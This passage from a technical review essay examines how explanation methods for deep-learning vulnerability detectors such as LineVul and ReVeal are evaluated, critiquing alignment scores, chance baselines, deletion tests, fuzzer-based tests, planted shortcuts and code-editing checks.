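|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
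| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | LineVul | below 0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

LineVul trained on BigVul has an F1 of 0.91 but an alignment of only 0.09 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude from results like this that non-vulnerable lines drove most correct alarms.

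The 2026 journal article repeats the 2025 preprint's numbers and a few of its errors. Both versions give the number of vulnerable test functions as 1,005 in one place and 1,055 in another. The printed formula for attention sums the weights that a token gives to all the others, which always add up to 1 in each head. Every token would then have the same relevance, and a line's relevance would depend only on how many tokens it has. The first and last layers would also produce identical alignments, but they don't, so the researchers must have calculated something else, probably the weight that each token receives.

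### What an alignment of 0.1 means

An alignment of 1 requires a relevance of exactly 1 on every labelled line and 0 on all the others. Suppose a function has 20 lines, the one vulnerable line has a relevance of 1.0, and the other 19 have 0.3 each. The vulnerable line ranks first, but the alignment is only 1 / (1 + 5.7) = 0.149. If instead a harmless line has a relevance of 1.0, the vulnerable line has 0.9 and the other 18 have 0, the wrong line ranks first, but the alignment is higher, at 0.9 / (1 + 1) = 0.45.

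The measure thus depends heavily on how concentrated the relevance is. In the `strcpy` example, raising line 14 to the maximum relevance without changing the other lines would have raised the alignment to only 1 / 8.3921 = 0.119, about the average for LineVul.

An explanation that gives every line a relevance of 1 carries no information, so it is a natural baseline. Its alignment equals the share of lines that are labelled. In BigVul, this share is 7% for the median vulnerable function, at least 2.5% for three quarters of the functions, and at least 20% for a quarter of them. The average share is therefore at least (0 + 2.5 + 7 + 20) / 4 = 7.4%, and probably a good deal more, because this calculation uses the lowest possible value for each quarter of the functions. A detector that flagged every function and highlighted every line would have an alignment of at least 0.074. The models trained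 on BigVul and Devign have alignments between 0.078 and 0.138, so they may be no better than this.

Random relevance would score about as well as the flat explanation. If each line's relevance is a random number between 0 and 1, and a share *p* of the lines are labelled, the alignment is roughly *p* / (1 + *p*). For one labelled line in 20, that is 0.048, compared with the flat explanation's 0.05. Pintore and colleagues report neither baseline, although calculating both for their test functions would require no further training.

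Long functions lower the scores further. The models process at most 510 tokens, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions (40%) are longer than that. A labelled line beyond this limit has no tokens to score, so it adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. If all of a function's labelled lines are beyond the limit, its alignment is 0 regardless of the model. If this applied to all 426 functions, the worst case, no detector could average more than 629 / 1,055 = 0.60.

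These functions could also give firmer evidence than any attribution method, because a detector cannot have relied on lines it never received. If LineVul flags many functions whose labelled lines were all cut off, it must be using something else. Pintore and colleagues acknowledge truncation as a limitation but don't report how many labelled lines it removed.

A detector can also raise its alignment simply by flagging more code. The average covers only vulnerable functions, so false alarms don't affect it, but every miss adds a zero. CodeT5 trained on Devign has the highest alignment in the table, 0.138, and the lowest F1 of the eight detectors with a reported alignment. Its F1 of 0.10 is what flagging every function would give, since about 5% of the test functions are vulnerable. Reporting the alignment of detected functions separately from the share of vulnerable functions detected would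 avoid this problem.

The near-zero results for PrimeVul are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. To reach an F1 of 0.17, CodeBERT must have caught at least 93 of 1,005 vulnerable functions, even if it raised no false alarms. An average alignment of 0.0000433 over 1,005 functions adds up to 0.044, which is about what the `strcpy` function alone contributed for the model trained on Devign. That total is less than 0.0005 per function when spread over 93 functions.

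Both numbers could be correct if nearly all of the functions that CodeBERT caught had their labelled lines beyond the cut. Otherwise, one of them is probably wrong. Until somebody resolves this, the PrimeVul rows are poor evidence that training on cleaner labels makes a detector rely on the wrong lines.

### Top-k line accuracy

Top-k line accuracy is the share of functions in which at least one labelled line is among the *k* lines with the highest relevance. It uses only the order of the lines, so it doesn't depend on how concentrated the relevance is. The 20-line function with the perfect ranking counts as a success even for *k* = 1. `greet` fails for *k* = 1, because the harmless `printf` line comes first, but succeeds for *k* = 2.

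This measure also needs a baseline. If a function has *L* lines and *v* of them are labelled, a random order puts at least one labelled line in the top *k* with probability

$$1 - \binom{L-v}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k}$$

| Function | Top-1 by chance | Top-5 by chance | Top-10 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines, 1 labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 lines, 1 labelled | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 lines, 3 labelled | 15% | 60% | 89% |
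| 100 lines, 7 labelled | 7% | 31% | 53% |

A top-10 accuracy of 80% would be impressive for the functions in the last row but worse than chance for those in the row above. *LineVD* (2022) reports a top-5 accuracy of 0.695 for IVDetect, a graph-based detector that uses GNNExplainer to pick out statements, and 0.900 for LineVD, which classifies each statement directly. LineVD therefore ranks statements better, but IVDetect's margin over guessing depends on the size of the functions and the number of labelled lines in each.

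Other ranking measures have their own chance levels. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) sums token importance into line scores and uses the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the first labelled line. With one labelled line among 20, a random order scores 0.18 on average. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) reports, among other measures, the share of vulnerable lines found in the top 20% of all lines. The chance level for this measure is 20%, which makes the results easier to interpret.

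Random order may be too easy a baseline. *ANVIL* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) hides one line at a time, has a language model fill it in, and scores the original line by how much it differs from the model's version. The paper evaluates these scores with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable line scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On 256 vulnerable and 256 clean lines, the best combined score reached 0.615, while counting the nodes in a line's syntax tree, which measures only the line's complexity, reached 0.556.

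Long lines, such as the `printf` line in `greet`, also tend to have high line relevance, so an explanation could beat random order for that reason alone. Ranking the lines by length would be a stricter baseline and would take very little computation.

High line accuracy is evidence about a detector's reasons only if the line scores come from the detector. *LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues) trains a model to write out the vulnerable lines and finds that it outperforms explanation-based methods. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) builds on this approach and reaches a top-1 accuracy of 83.79%. In 90.83% of cases, the generated text did not exactly match any line of the function, so X-LocVul replaces it with the most similar real line, which may not contain the flaw. In X-LocVul, one model detects vulnerabilities and another locates them, so the second could find the right line even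 if the first flagged the function for an unrelated reason.

Le and Huynh also show how a control can change the interpretation of a result. They trained their detector to predict both whether a function was vulnerable and the CWE type of its flaw, then trained it again with the types randomly shuffled. The two versions were statistically indistinguishable on the main detection measures, so there was no evidence that the meaning of the types had helped.

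### Earlier results with a chance level

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, did include a random baseline. They tested seven detectors with ten explanation methods, five for graph-based detectors and five for token-based ones, on functions from SARD and BigVul that the detectors had correctly flagged. For each function, they selected up to seven of the highest-scoring tokens or graph nodes and measured the share of all tokens or nodes in the labelled lines that this selection included. They compared this share with the average for five random selections and with the maximum possible, where every selected item belongs to a labelled line. The maximum is below 100% because the labelled lines often contain more than seven tokens.

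The table gives some results for TokenLSTM, a neural network that reads a function as a sequence of tokens. The labelled lines are those involved in the fix. SHAP estimates each token's contribution to a prediction by hiding different sets of tokens and comparing the resulting predictions.

| Top seven tokens | SARD | BigVul |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.17 | 0.04 |
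| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.85 | 0.30 |

SHAP covers 16% of the distance from chance to the ceiling on both SARD, (0.23 − 0.11) / (0.85 − 0.11), and BigVul, (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05). Its raw score is more than twice as high on SARD because the datasets have different chance levels and ceilings. Layer-wise relevance propagation does slightly worse than chance on BigVul.

Some graph explanations did much worse. For ReVeal and Devign on BigVul, all five methods covered clearly less of the labelled code than randomly chosen nodes. Scores this far below chance mean the methods systematically favoured other parts of the program.

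Cheng and colleagues also show that the result depends on which lines count as the flaw. In one SARD program, line 3 reserves a 50-character buffer and line 9 copies 99 characters into it. SARD labels line 9, where the overflow happens, but the fix enlarges the buffer by changing lines 3–5. An explanation that highlights only line 9 covers all the code that triggers the flaw but none of the code the fix changes.

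The choice between triggering lines and fix lines also affected how the methods ranked. For the graph-based detector DeepWuKong, GradCAM, which scores nodes using gradients, was the best of the five methods at covering the triggering lines, but two others covered far more of the fix lines. Cheng and colleagues point out that the triggering line is usually the same before and after the fix. A detector that has learned to tell the two versions apart therefore relies little on that line.

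*Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?* (Marchetto, 2024) applied SHAP to Java code, using VulDeePecker and JavaBert, a language model pre-trained on Java. The dataset has 20,155 functions, 12% of them vulnerable. A statement counts as vulnerable if the fixing commit removed it. Marchetto averaged the SHAP values of each statement's tokens and selected the statements that scored at least 60% of the function's average. A second rule used the largest absolute token value in each statement instead.

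| | VulDeePecker | JavaBert |
|---|---|---|
| Functions: balanced accuracy | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Functions: F1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Statements: balanced accuracy | 0.51–0.53 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Statements: F1 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.39–0.41 |

Selecting statements at random gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average. The explanations were hardly better than that, even for JavaBert, which was very good at classifying whole functions.

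Marchetto finds it encouraging that the vulnerable statements which the explanations missed were close to selected ones, on average fewer than nine statements away, but gives no baseline for this distance. With JavaBert, the explanations selected almost half of all statements. Selecting half at random would leave, on average, less than one statement between an unselected statement and the nearest selected one. Marchetto's averages for JavaBert were 5 and 6, although a few large gaps may have raised them. The statements that the explanations selected were therefore probably no closer to the missed ones than a random selection would have been.

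### Poor model, poor explanation or poor labels

LineVul's alignment of about 0.1 shows that attribution methods spread relevance well beyond the labelled lines. LineVul may rely on irrelevant code, the explanation may be wrong about what LineVul used, or the labels may mark the wrong lines.

Labelling errors alone could account for much of the shortfall. When Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, only 39 were the source of a vulnerability. A perfect detector would classify the other 61 as not vulnerable, and each would count as a miss with an alignment of 0. Even with perfect explanations for the 39, its average alignment across the 100 functions would be at most 0.39.

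The alignment also depends on the explanation method. For CodeT5 trained on BigVul, it is 0.122 with first-layer attention and 0.078 with integrated gradients. The model, functions and labels are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the method. Higher alignment doesn't show that a method is more faithful, because a faithful explanation of a detector that relies on shortcuts should have low alignment. Choosing between the methods requires tests that don't use the labelled lines. The next section covers these tests.

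Cheng and colleagues tested how much depends on the model by changing only the training and keeping the explanation methods and labels the same. They used SARD, whose labels are reliable, and collected pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions with equal numbers of lines, so that the two differed mainly in the lines of the fix. They retrained three detectors on these pairs and compared them with the original detectors, which were about as accurate on the same test functions. The table shows the share of the fix lines that the top seven nodes or tokens covered.

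| Detector and explanation method | Original training | Retrained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ReVeal, GradCAM | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| ReVeal, GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ReVeal, PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| TokenLSTM, SHAP | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The GradCAM and SHAP explanations covered much more of the fix after retraining, which suggests that the original detectors had relied partly on other differences between vulnerable and clean code. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which look for an influential subgraph, showed no such improvement. PGExplainer's coverage fell, so someone who had used only that method would have concluded that retraining made ReVeal worse.

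## Whether an explanation shows what the detector used

An explanation is faithful if it highlights what the detector used, and it has veracity if the code it highlights is related to the real flaw. When a detector flags vulnerable code for a reason unrelated to the flaw, no explanation can have both properties. For example, if a detector flags the Zend function because of its zero-filled matrix, a faithful explanation has to highlight the matrix. An explanation that highlights the unchecked conversion would identify the bug but not what the detector used.

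It is therefore risky to choose an explanation method by how often it highlights the lines labelled as flawed. A team that does so may discard the method that shows what the detector used, and may never find the shortcut because the highlighted lines look sensible. The same choice would suit a developer who only wants to repair PHP code.

### Three explanations of one prediction

Ganz and colleagues show how far explanation methods can disagree, using CVE-2016-1834, the libxml2 flaw in which a length counter overflows. They explained a single ReVeal prediction with GNNExplainer, GradCAM and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input.

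| Line | What it does | Highlighted by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | adds one to the length counter, which can overflow | SmoothGrad |
| 8 | returns the counter | SmoothGrad |
| 23 | stores the returned length as `size` | GradCAM |
| 26 | reserves memory, too little if `size` is negative | GNNExplainer |
| 31 | copies the text and crashes | none of the three |
| 32 | ends the string, but never runs if line 31 crashes | GradCAM |

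Ganz and colleagues call line 8 a false positive, although it passes on the overflowed count. ReVeal stopped flagging the code when they deleted lines 6 and 8, but still flagged it when they deleted line 26 instead. So the prediction depended on the lines SmoothGrad highlighted and not on the line GNNExplainer highlighted, which is much closer to the crash.

But deleting line 6 also stops the counter from overflowing. ReVeal's prediction may have changed because the flaw was gone, or because a length function that never counts anything is unlike the code ReVeal was trained on.

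### Descriptive accuracy and sparsity

Descriptive accuracy applies the same deletion test to a whole dataset. An analyst deletes the *k* most relevant lines from every function and measures how much the detector's accuracy falls:

$$DA_k = \mathrm{acc}(D) - \mathrm{acc}(D_{-k})$$

Here *D* is the test set and *D*₋ₖ is the same set after the deletions. A large drop suggests that the explanations identified code the detector needed. For a single function, one can use the drop in predicted probability instead. The line relevance for `greet` ranked the harmless `printf` line first. If deleting that line only lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.90, but deleting the `strcpy` line lowers it to 0.35, the ranking misrepresents what the detector relied on.

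Sparsity measures how little code an explanation highlights. Ganz and colleagues rescale each line's relevance to between 0 and 1 and calculate sparsity as the share of lines below 0.5. In `greet`, three of the five lines are below 0.5, so the sparsity is 60%. An explanation that highlighted only the closing brace would reach 80%, so high sparsity is useful only if the highlighted lines are the ones the detector used.

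The usual objection to descriptive accuracy, as to all removal methods, is that deletion produces unnatural code. Deleting line 2 of `greet`, for example, removes the declaration of `buf`, so the function no longer compiles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this objection into its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict what happens when somebody edits the input, and the edits must be of a kind included in the model's training. An ordinary detector has not been trained on functions with parts deleted, so deletion tests fail the second condition.

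The objection matters in practice. Cheng and colleagues found that detectors still reacted to edits unrelated to the vulnerability even after retraining on balanced data, which undermines any score that comes from perturbing the input. They also found that fidelity, one such score, had little correlation with how much of the vulnerable code an explanation covered. This could be because the detectors often relied on other code or because the fidelity scores were noisy.

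Different tests of faithfulness can also rank explanation methods differently. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) compared deletion with a test of how much an explanation changes when the text is altered adversarially. Plain gradients did moderately well under deletion but came last in the adversarial test. Multiplying the gradients by the input gave much worse results under deletion but competitive ones in the adversarial test. LIME and SHAP, which both perturb the input, did well in the adversarial test across datasets.

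For images, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports faithfulness correlations, which measure how closely the summed scores of a set of features track the change in output when those features are removed. For integrated gradients, the correlations range from −0.05 to 0.08 across eight networks, and LIME does no better. Either these scores barely predict the effect of removing pixels, or removing pixels is a poor way to test them.

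### What attention leaves out

Attention weights have an additional problem, which follows from how a model uses them. In each layer, the new representation of token *i* includes the sum

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where *v*ⱼ is a vector calculated from token *j*. The weight is only half of each term. Suppose a semicolon has a weight of 0.9 and a vector that would push the output up by 0.1, while `strcpy` has a weight of 0.1 and a vector worth 2.0. The semicolon contributes 0.09 and `strcpy` 0.20, although the semicolon gets nine times as much attention. In deeper layers, the semicolon's vector also contains information from other tokens, so attention to it may really be attention to the rest of the line.

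*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) cites Serrano and Smith's 2019 finding that attention heads can highlight tokens that the syntax requires but that have no causal influence on the prediction. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), explanations based only on attention did notably worse on text classification than SHAP and gradient-based methods.

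The relatively high alignment of first-layer attention in the tests by Pintore and colleagues doesn't answer this criticism, because alignment measures veracity.

Attention can still do well on deletion tests. In Ganz and colleagues' experiments, the attention-based explanations built into the detectors LineVul and VulDeeLocator had up to 400% higher descriptive accuracy than the explanation methods applied to Devign and ReVeal. But the detectors differed too, and LineVul may simply be more sensitive to deleted lines.

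### Aiming a fuzzer at the highlighted lines

Ganz and colleagues wanted a test of explanations that relied neither on labelled lines nor on the detector's own output. They used a fuzzer, a program that runs other software over and over with generated inputs and records which inputs crash it. Theirs, AFLGo, favours inputs whose execution comes closer to lines chosen in advance. For each function, they aimed AFLGo at the ten most relevant lines for an hour. They then replayed the crashes in a debugger with a breakpoint on each highlighted line, and calculated three measures:

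- Crashes per path divides the number of distinct crashes by the number of distinct execution paths that the fuzzer found. Scattered highlights send the fuzzer all over the program and produce crashes by sheer coverage, which the division corrects for.
- Breakpoints hit is the average share of highlighted lines that run during a crash.
- Crash distance is how much of the execution lies between a highlighted line and the crash. The paper defines it in executed statements but reports it in seconds.

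They explained Devign and ReVeal with GradCAM, SmoothGrad, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and used the built-in explanations of LineVul and VulDeeLocator. The test programs were libxml2 (65 vulnerable versions), the Flash library Libming (69) and the image library Giflib (8). None of these programs' code was in the training data. As a baseline, they highlighted random lines in functions known to contain bugs. They repeated everything five times.

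| Lines highlighted by | Breakpoints hit | Crash distance (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| GradCAM | 9.26% | 0.097 |
| LineVul | 9.97% | 0.084 |
| PGExplainer | 10.04% | 0.088 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.54% | 0.094 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.06% | 0.077 |
| GNNExplainer | 15.48% | 0.084 |

GNNExplainer hit almost twice as many breakpoints as random highlighting, but only about 1.5 of ten highlighted lines ran during a crash, compared with 0.8 for random lines. GradCAM beat random highlighting by one percentage point, and for Devign alone it did worse than random.

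The results for crashes per path are less clear. Ganz and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to each series and compared how steeply the curves rose. On libxml2, GNNExplainer had the steepest curve of all with Devign (0.48) but was below random highlighting with ReVeal (0.21 against 0.25). The methods designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, came first in four of the six combinations of program and detector. The researchers cite this as evidence for such methods, but two of the four methods are of this type, so by chance alone one of them would come first in three combinations on average.

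Highlighted lines also helped to reproduce known vulnerabilities. AFLGo, aimed at the lines SmoothGrad highlighted for Devign, triggered CVE-2018-11226 in three and a half hours. AFL, the undirected fuzzer on which AFLGo is based, had not triggered it after 24 hours. But AFL had no target, so part of AFLGo's gain may come from being pointed to the right function, and any line in that function might have helped.

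Descriptive accuracy ranked the methods differently, favouring GradCAM and SmoothGrad over the graph methods for ReVeal. Ganz and colleagues conclude that this measure is misleading, and compare the problem to a model that uses water to tell boats from cars. Deleting the water ruins the model's predictions, so an explanation that highlights water gets a high descriptive accuracy even though water is not a boat.

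That is a good reason not to use descriptive accuracy to find boats, but someone who wants to know why the model mistakes a car beside a lake for a boat needs the explanation that highlights the water. The fuzzer measures veracity, so it can help a developer choose a method for locating bugs in code. To diagnose a detector, the developer needs to know what the detector used, and deletion tests at least address that question.

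Fuzzing also misses many flaws, because the fuzzer has to find an input that reaches the flaw within the time limit, and the flaw has to crash the program. Ganz and colleagues compiled the programs with a tool that turns more memory errors into crashes, but a missing permission check can still expose private data while the program runs normally. The fuzzer can't test a highlighted line in unreachable code, and a small program with few bugs yields too few crashes to compare methods. Ganz and colleagues recommend examining samples by hand in such cases.

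Crash distance even penalizes explanations for highlighting some root causes. In the libxml2 code, the counter overflows at line 6, which is further from the crash than line 26, so an explanation that highlights line 6 scores worse than one that highlights line 26.

### Planting a known fault

The most direct test of faithfulness is to explain a model whose fault is already known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image models. To create a shortcut, they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

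They then compared 15 attribution methods against two references. The first was the attribution that the same method gave for the background alone. Similarity to this reference ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, on a scale where random noise scores almost zero, so the methods did reveal the background. The second was an ideal map that marked all of the background and none of the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but VarGrad, which scored 0.98 against the first reference, scored only 0.075. Even when the fault is known, how researchers judge a method can depend on what they expect a good explanation to look like.

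The methods did worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the explanations of an image from two models, one trained with its correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the explanation would hardly help anyone spot the wrong label. Explanations would therefore probably be of little help in finding the many wrong labels in BigVul, where somebody has to read each function and its fix to find them.

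In another test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the layer nearest the output. The explanation should change, because the network has lost what it learned. But explanations from guided backpropagation and several related methods, including some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, barely changed. Such explanations mostly reflect features of the input. Arp and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine VulDeePecker, so it is worth checking whether a variant passes this test before relying on it.

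Fifty-four people also used the predictions and explanations to judge whether models were fit to sell. They rejected models trained on wrong labels or given random weights, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They were uncertain about the model that relied on the background shortcut. Its median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the explanation method, and some participants still recommended it. Users need explanations most when a model relies on a shortcut, because its predictions look fine.

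The researchers in that experiment knew where to look, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user doesn't. One of their shortcuts was a hospital tag added to the X-ray images of only one class. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it did so in fewer than 10%. The table shows how closely integrated gradients matched a map that marks only the tag.

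| Images that contain the tag | Model relies on the tag | Model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog-breed models, the explanations look almost the same whether or not the model uses the tag. A feature can score highly just because it is conspicuous. In code, `memcpy` or `{{` could be highlighted for the same reason, so someone has to test the detector before concluding that it relies on them.

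The methods were also poor at revealing when a model relied on a blurred background, which has no sharp outline to highlight. Function length and indentation pose a similar problem, because a detector can use them without any one line getting a high score.

Among 200 study participants, those who were not told about a possible shortcut did not reliably reject the faulty models, whichever method they used. Of those who were told, only users of TCAV, which measures the influence of concepts the user defines in advance, reliably rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts. Results for text may also differ. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastings and colleagues in which a method's success depended on the task and the shortcut.

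Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, propose a collection of models with planted shortcuts, which they call decoys. They describe a decoy *d* by two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|X^d|}{|X|}, \qquad \text{productivity} = \frac{\max_c |X^d_c|}{|X^d|}$$

*X* is the dataset, *X*ᵈ is the part of it that contains the decoy, and *c* is a label. Coverage is how common the decoy is, and productivity is how often it appears with its most frequent label. The combination of `float`, `{{` and `}}` in the Zend example has a productivity of about 75%. A model is more likely to learn a decoy when both are high and nothing easier to learn predicts the label.

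Decoys should also look natural, or people will notice them without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues removed all negative reviews containing the word "movie" from a training set of film reviews. The new model's accuracy on test sentences with that word fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing, so the model had learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a good review.

The decoy word occurs in fewer than 3.3% of the sentences, and explanations of the other sentences look normal. A person who reads 20 explanations chosen at random has about a 51% chance of never seeing the decoy (0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.51). Reading about 90 brings that chance below 5%. Most evaluations avoid this difficulty by showing people only affected examples.

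### Looking at internal activations

Recent work also examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) studied Gemma-2-2b, a small general language model, on 472 functions from PrimeVul. The attention heads that differed most between vulnerable and clean functions focused more sharply on the clean ones. The researchers conclude that the model mainly recognises safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and flags code that lacks them.

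They tested this by disabling parts of the model and rerunning it on functions that it had classified correctly.

| Disabled part | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Clean functions still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These parts clearly matter, but the results don't fit the proposed explanation well. The head in layer 0 is one of the supposed safety detectors. If the model flagged code whenever such heads found nothing safe, disabling one should have produced more alarms, but it produced fewer.

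The percentages match a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 clean functions, so the model may have called most code clean to begin with. Damage to almost any part of the model could then make it return to calling code clean. Disabling 20 random neurons would show whether the chosen ones have a different effect. Longer functions also spread attention over more tokens, which could explain the sharper focus on clean code if the clean functions are shorter.

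Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, looked for information about vulnerabilities in eight code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They used pairs of vulnerable and fixed C functions, averaged the activations of each group, and took the direction from one average to the other:

$$\hat d = \frac{\bar v - \bar s}{\lVert \bar v - \bar s \rVert}$$

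In 87–88% of unseen pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the fixed one. But a linear classifier that received one function at a time reached a ROC-AUC of only about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

Both results can be true because functions differ from each other far more than a function differs from its fix. If one pair scores 5.1 and 5.0 and another scores 2.1 and 2.0, the vulnerable version scores higher both times, but no single threshold separates the vulnerable versions from the fixed ones.

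Vulnerable functions in Melo and colleagues' main dataset are 20% longer on average, but correcting for length left the single-function result unchanged, at 0.64 to 0.66. They acknowledge that the direction may partly encode the difference between code before and after any edit, security-related or not. Testing this would require before-and-after pairs from ordinary refactoring, which are scarce for C.

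*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports more positive results for linear classifiers on activations. It finds that they can detect vulnerable code, with better results for larger models. Its prompts could include a description of the vulnerability type and labelled examples, which may account for some of the difference.

The activations may also contain information that doesn't affect the verdict. For example, a model could represent a missing check while its verdict depends on something else. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes, as Al Atiiq and colleagues did by disabling parts of their model.

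### Checks to run before trusting an explanation

A practitioner can test an explanation method on a particular detector without labelled lines. The first two checks take little computation, but planting a shortcut requires retraining the detector.

1. **Randomise the weights.** Explain the same functions with the trained detector and with a copy whose weights are random, then compare how the two rank the tokens. The rankings should have little in common. Line relevance is less suitable here, because long lines can collect high totals in both.

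2. **Compare deletions with random ones.** Delete the top *k* lines, then several random sets of *k* lines with about the same number of tokens. If the output falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without the top lines but to 0.40 on average without random ones, the explanation accounts for a drop of only 0.10. Both versions are damaged code, so the comparison removes some of the effect of strangeness. Where possible, keep the code compilable.

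3. **Measure agreement against chance.** Two methods that each pick 10 of 40 lines at random will share 2.5 on average. Agreement well above that is mildly reassuring, though related methods can share the same mistakes. If they disagree, the deletion test can help to choose between them.

4. **Plant a shortcut.** Choose a harmless call, such as one that writes to a log, and remove the clean functions that contain it from the training data. Retrain, and confirm that the detector now wrongly flags clean functions with the call. Count how often the explanation ranks the call near the top, and repeat the count with the original detector. If the two counts are similar, the method can't tell a detector that relies on the call from one that doesn't.

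5. **Follow up on suspicious features.** Explain functions that contain the feature, and calculate the scores for the label it goes with, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. A random sample may contain hardly any such functions. If the feature keeps scoring highly, change it in the code and see whether the verdict changes.

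## Testing what a detector relies on by editing the code

Attribution scores can suggest what a detector relied on but can't confirm it. Pintore and colleagues, for example, traced most correct alarms to non-vulnerable lines, but the scores may be wrong. A direct test is to change the suspected code, run the detector again and see whether its prediction changes.

Comments can't make code vulnerable, yet *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* reports that at least one comment line had a positive score in 39% of the vulnerable BigVul functions that LineVul caught. The researchers cleaned the dataset by removing comments, adding patched functions and dropping 3,184 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions. LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but because they made these changes together, it is hard to tell how much removing the comments contributed.

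*Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) retrained LineVul on BigVul twice, once with blank lines removed and once with both blank lines and comments removed. The F1 was 0.85 with comments and 0.86 without, so LineVul doesn't need comments to score well. A model trained with comments may still use them, because a model retrained without them can learn to rely on something else. Deleting the comments from the test functions and rerunning the first model without retraining it would test this.

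### Keeping the flaw and removing it

A flaw-preserving edit leaves the vulnerability in place, so the prediction should stay the same. A flaw-removing edit repairs the code, so a prediction of "vulnerable" should change to "clean". Either test alone is easy to pass, because a detector that flags everything passes the first and one that changes its prediction after any edit passes the second. Together, the tests have four possible outcomes for a function that the detector correctly flagged.

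| After a flaw-preserving edit | After a flaw-removing edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| still vulnerable | clean | the prediction depends on the flaw |
| still vulnerable | still vulnerable | it depends on something neither edit touched |
| clean | clean | it is sensitive to changes in general |
| clean | still vulnerable | it depends on something only the flaw-preserving edit touched |

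Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, give an example from SARD, slightly shortened here:

```c
int *data = (int *)ALLOCA(10);
int source[10] = {0};
memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));
```

The programmer wanted room for ten integers but reserved ten bytes. An integer usually takes four bytes, so `memcpy` writes 40 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. SARD's repaired version reserves `10 * sizeof(int)` bytes. Das and colleagues wrote a tool, VIPer, that makes four edits to code like this.

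| Edit | Bytes reserved | Bytes copied | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | vulnerable |
| Reserve one byte less | 9 | 40 | vulnerable |
| Copy one byte more | 10 | 41 | vulnerable |
| Enlarge the buffer to fit | 40 | 40 | clean |
| Shorten the copy to fit | 10 | 10 | clean |

A detector that has learned to compare the two sizes should get all five right. A detector whose preprocessing hides the numbers, as VulDeePecker's did, will probably fail on the repaired versions.

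### Five detectors that ignored most repairs

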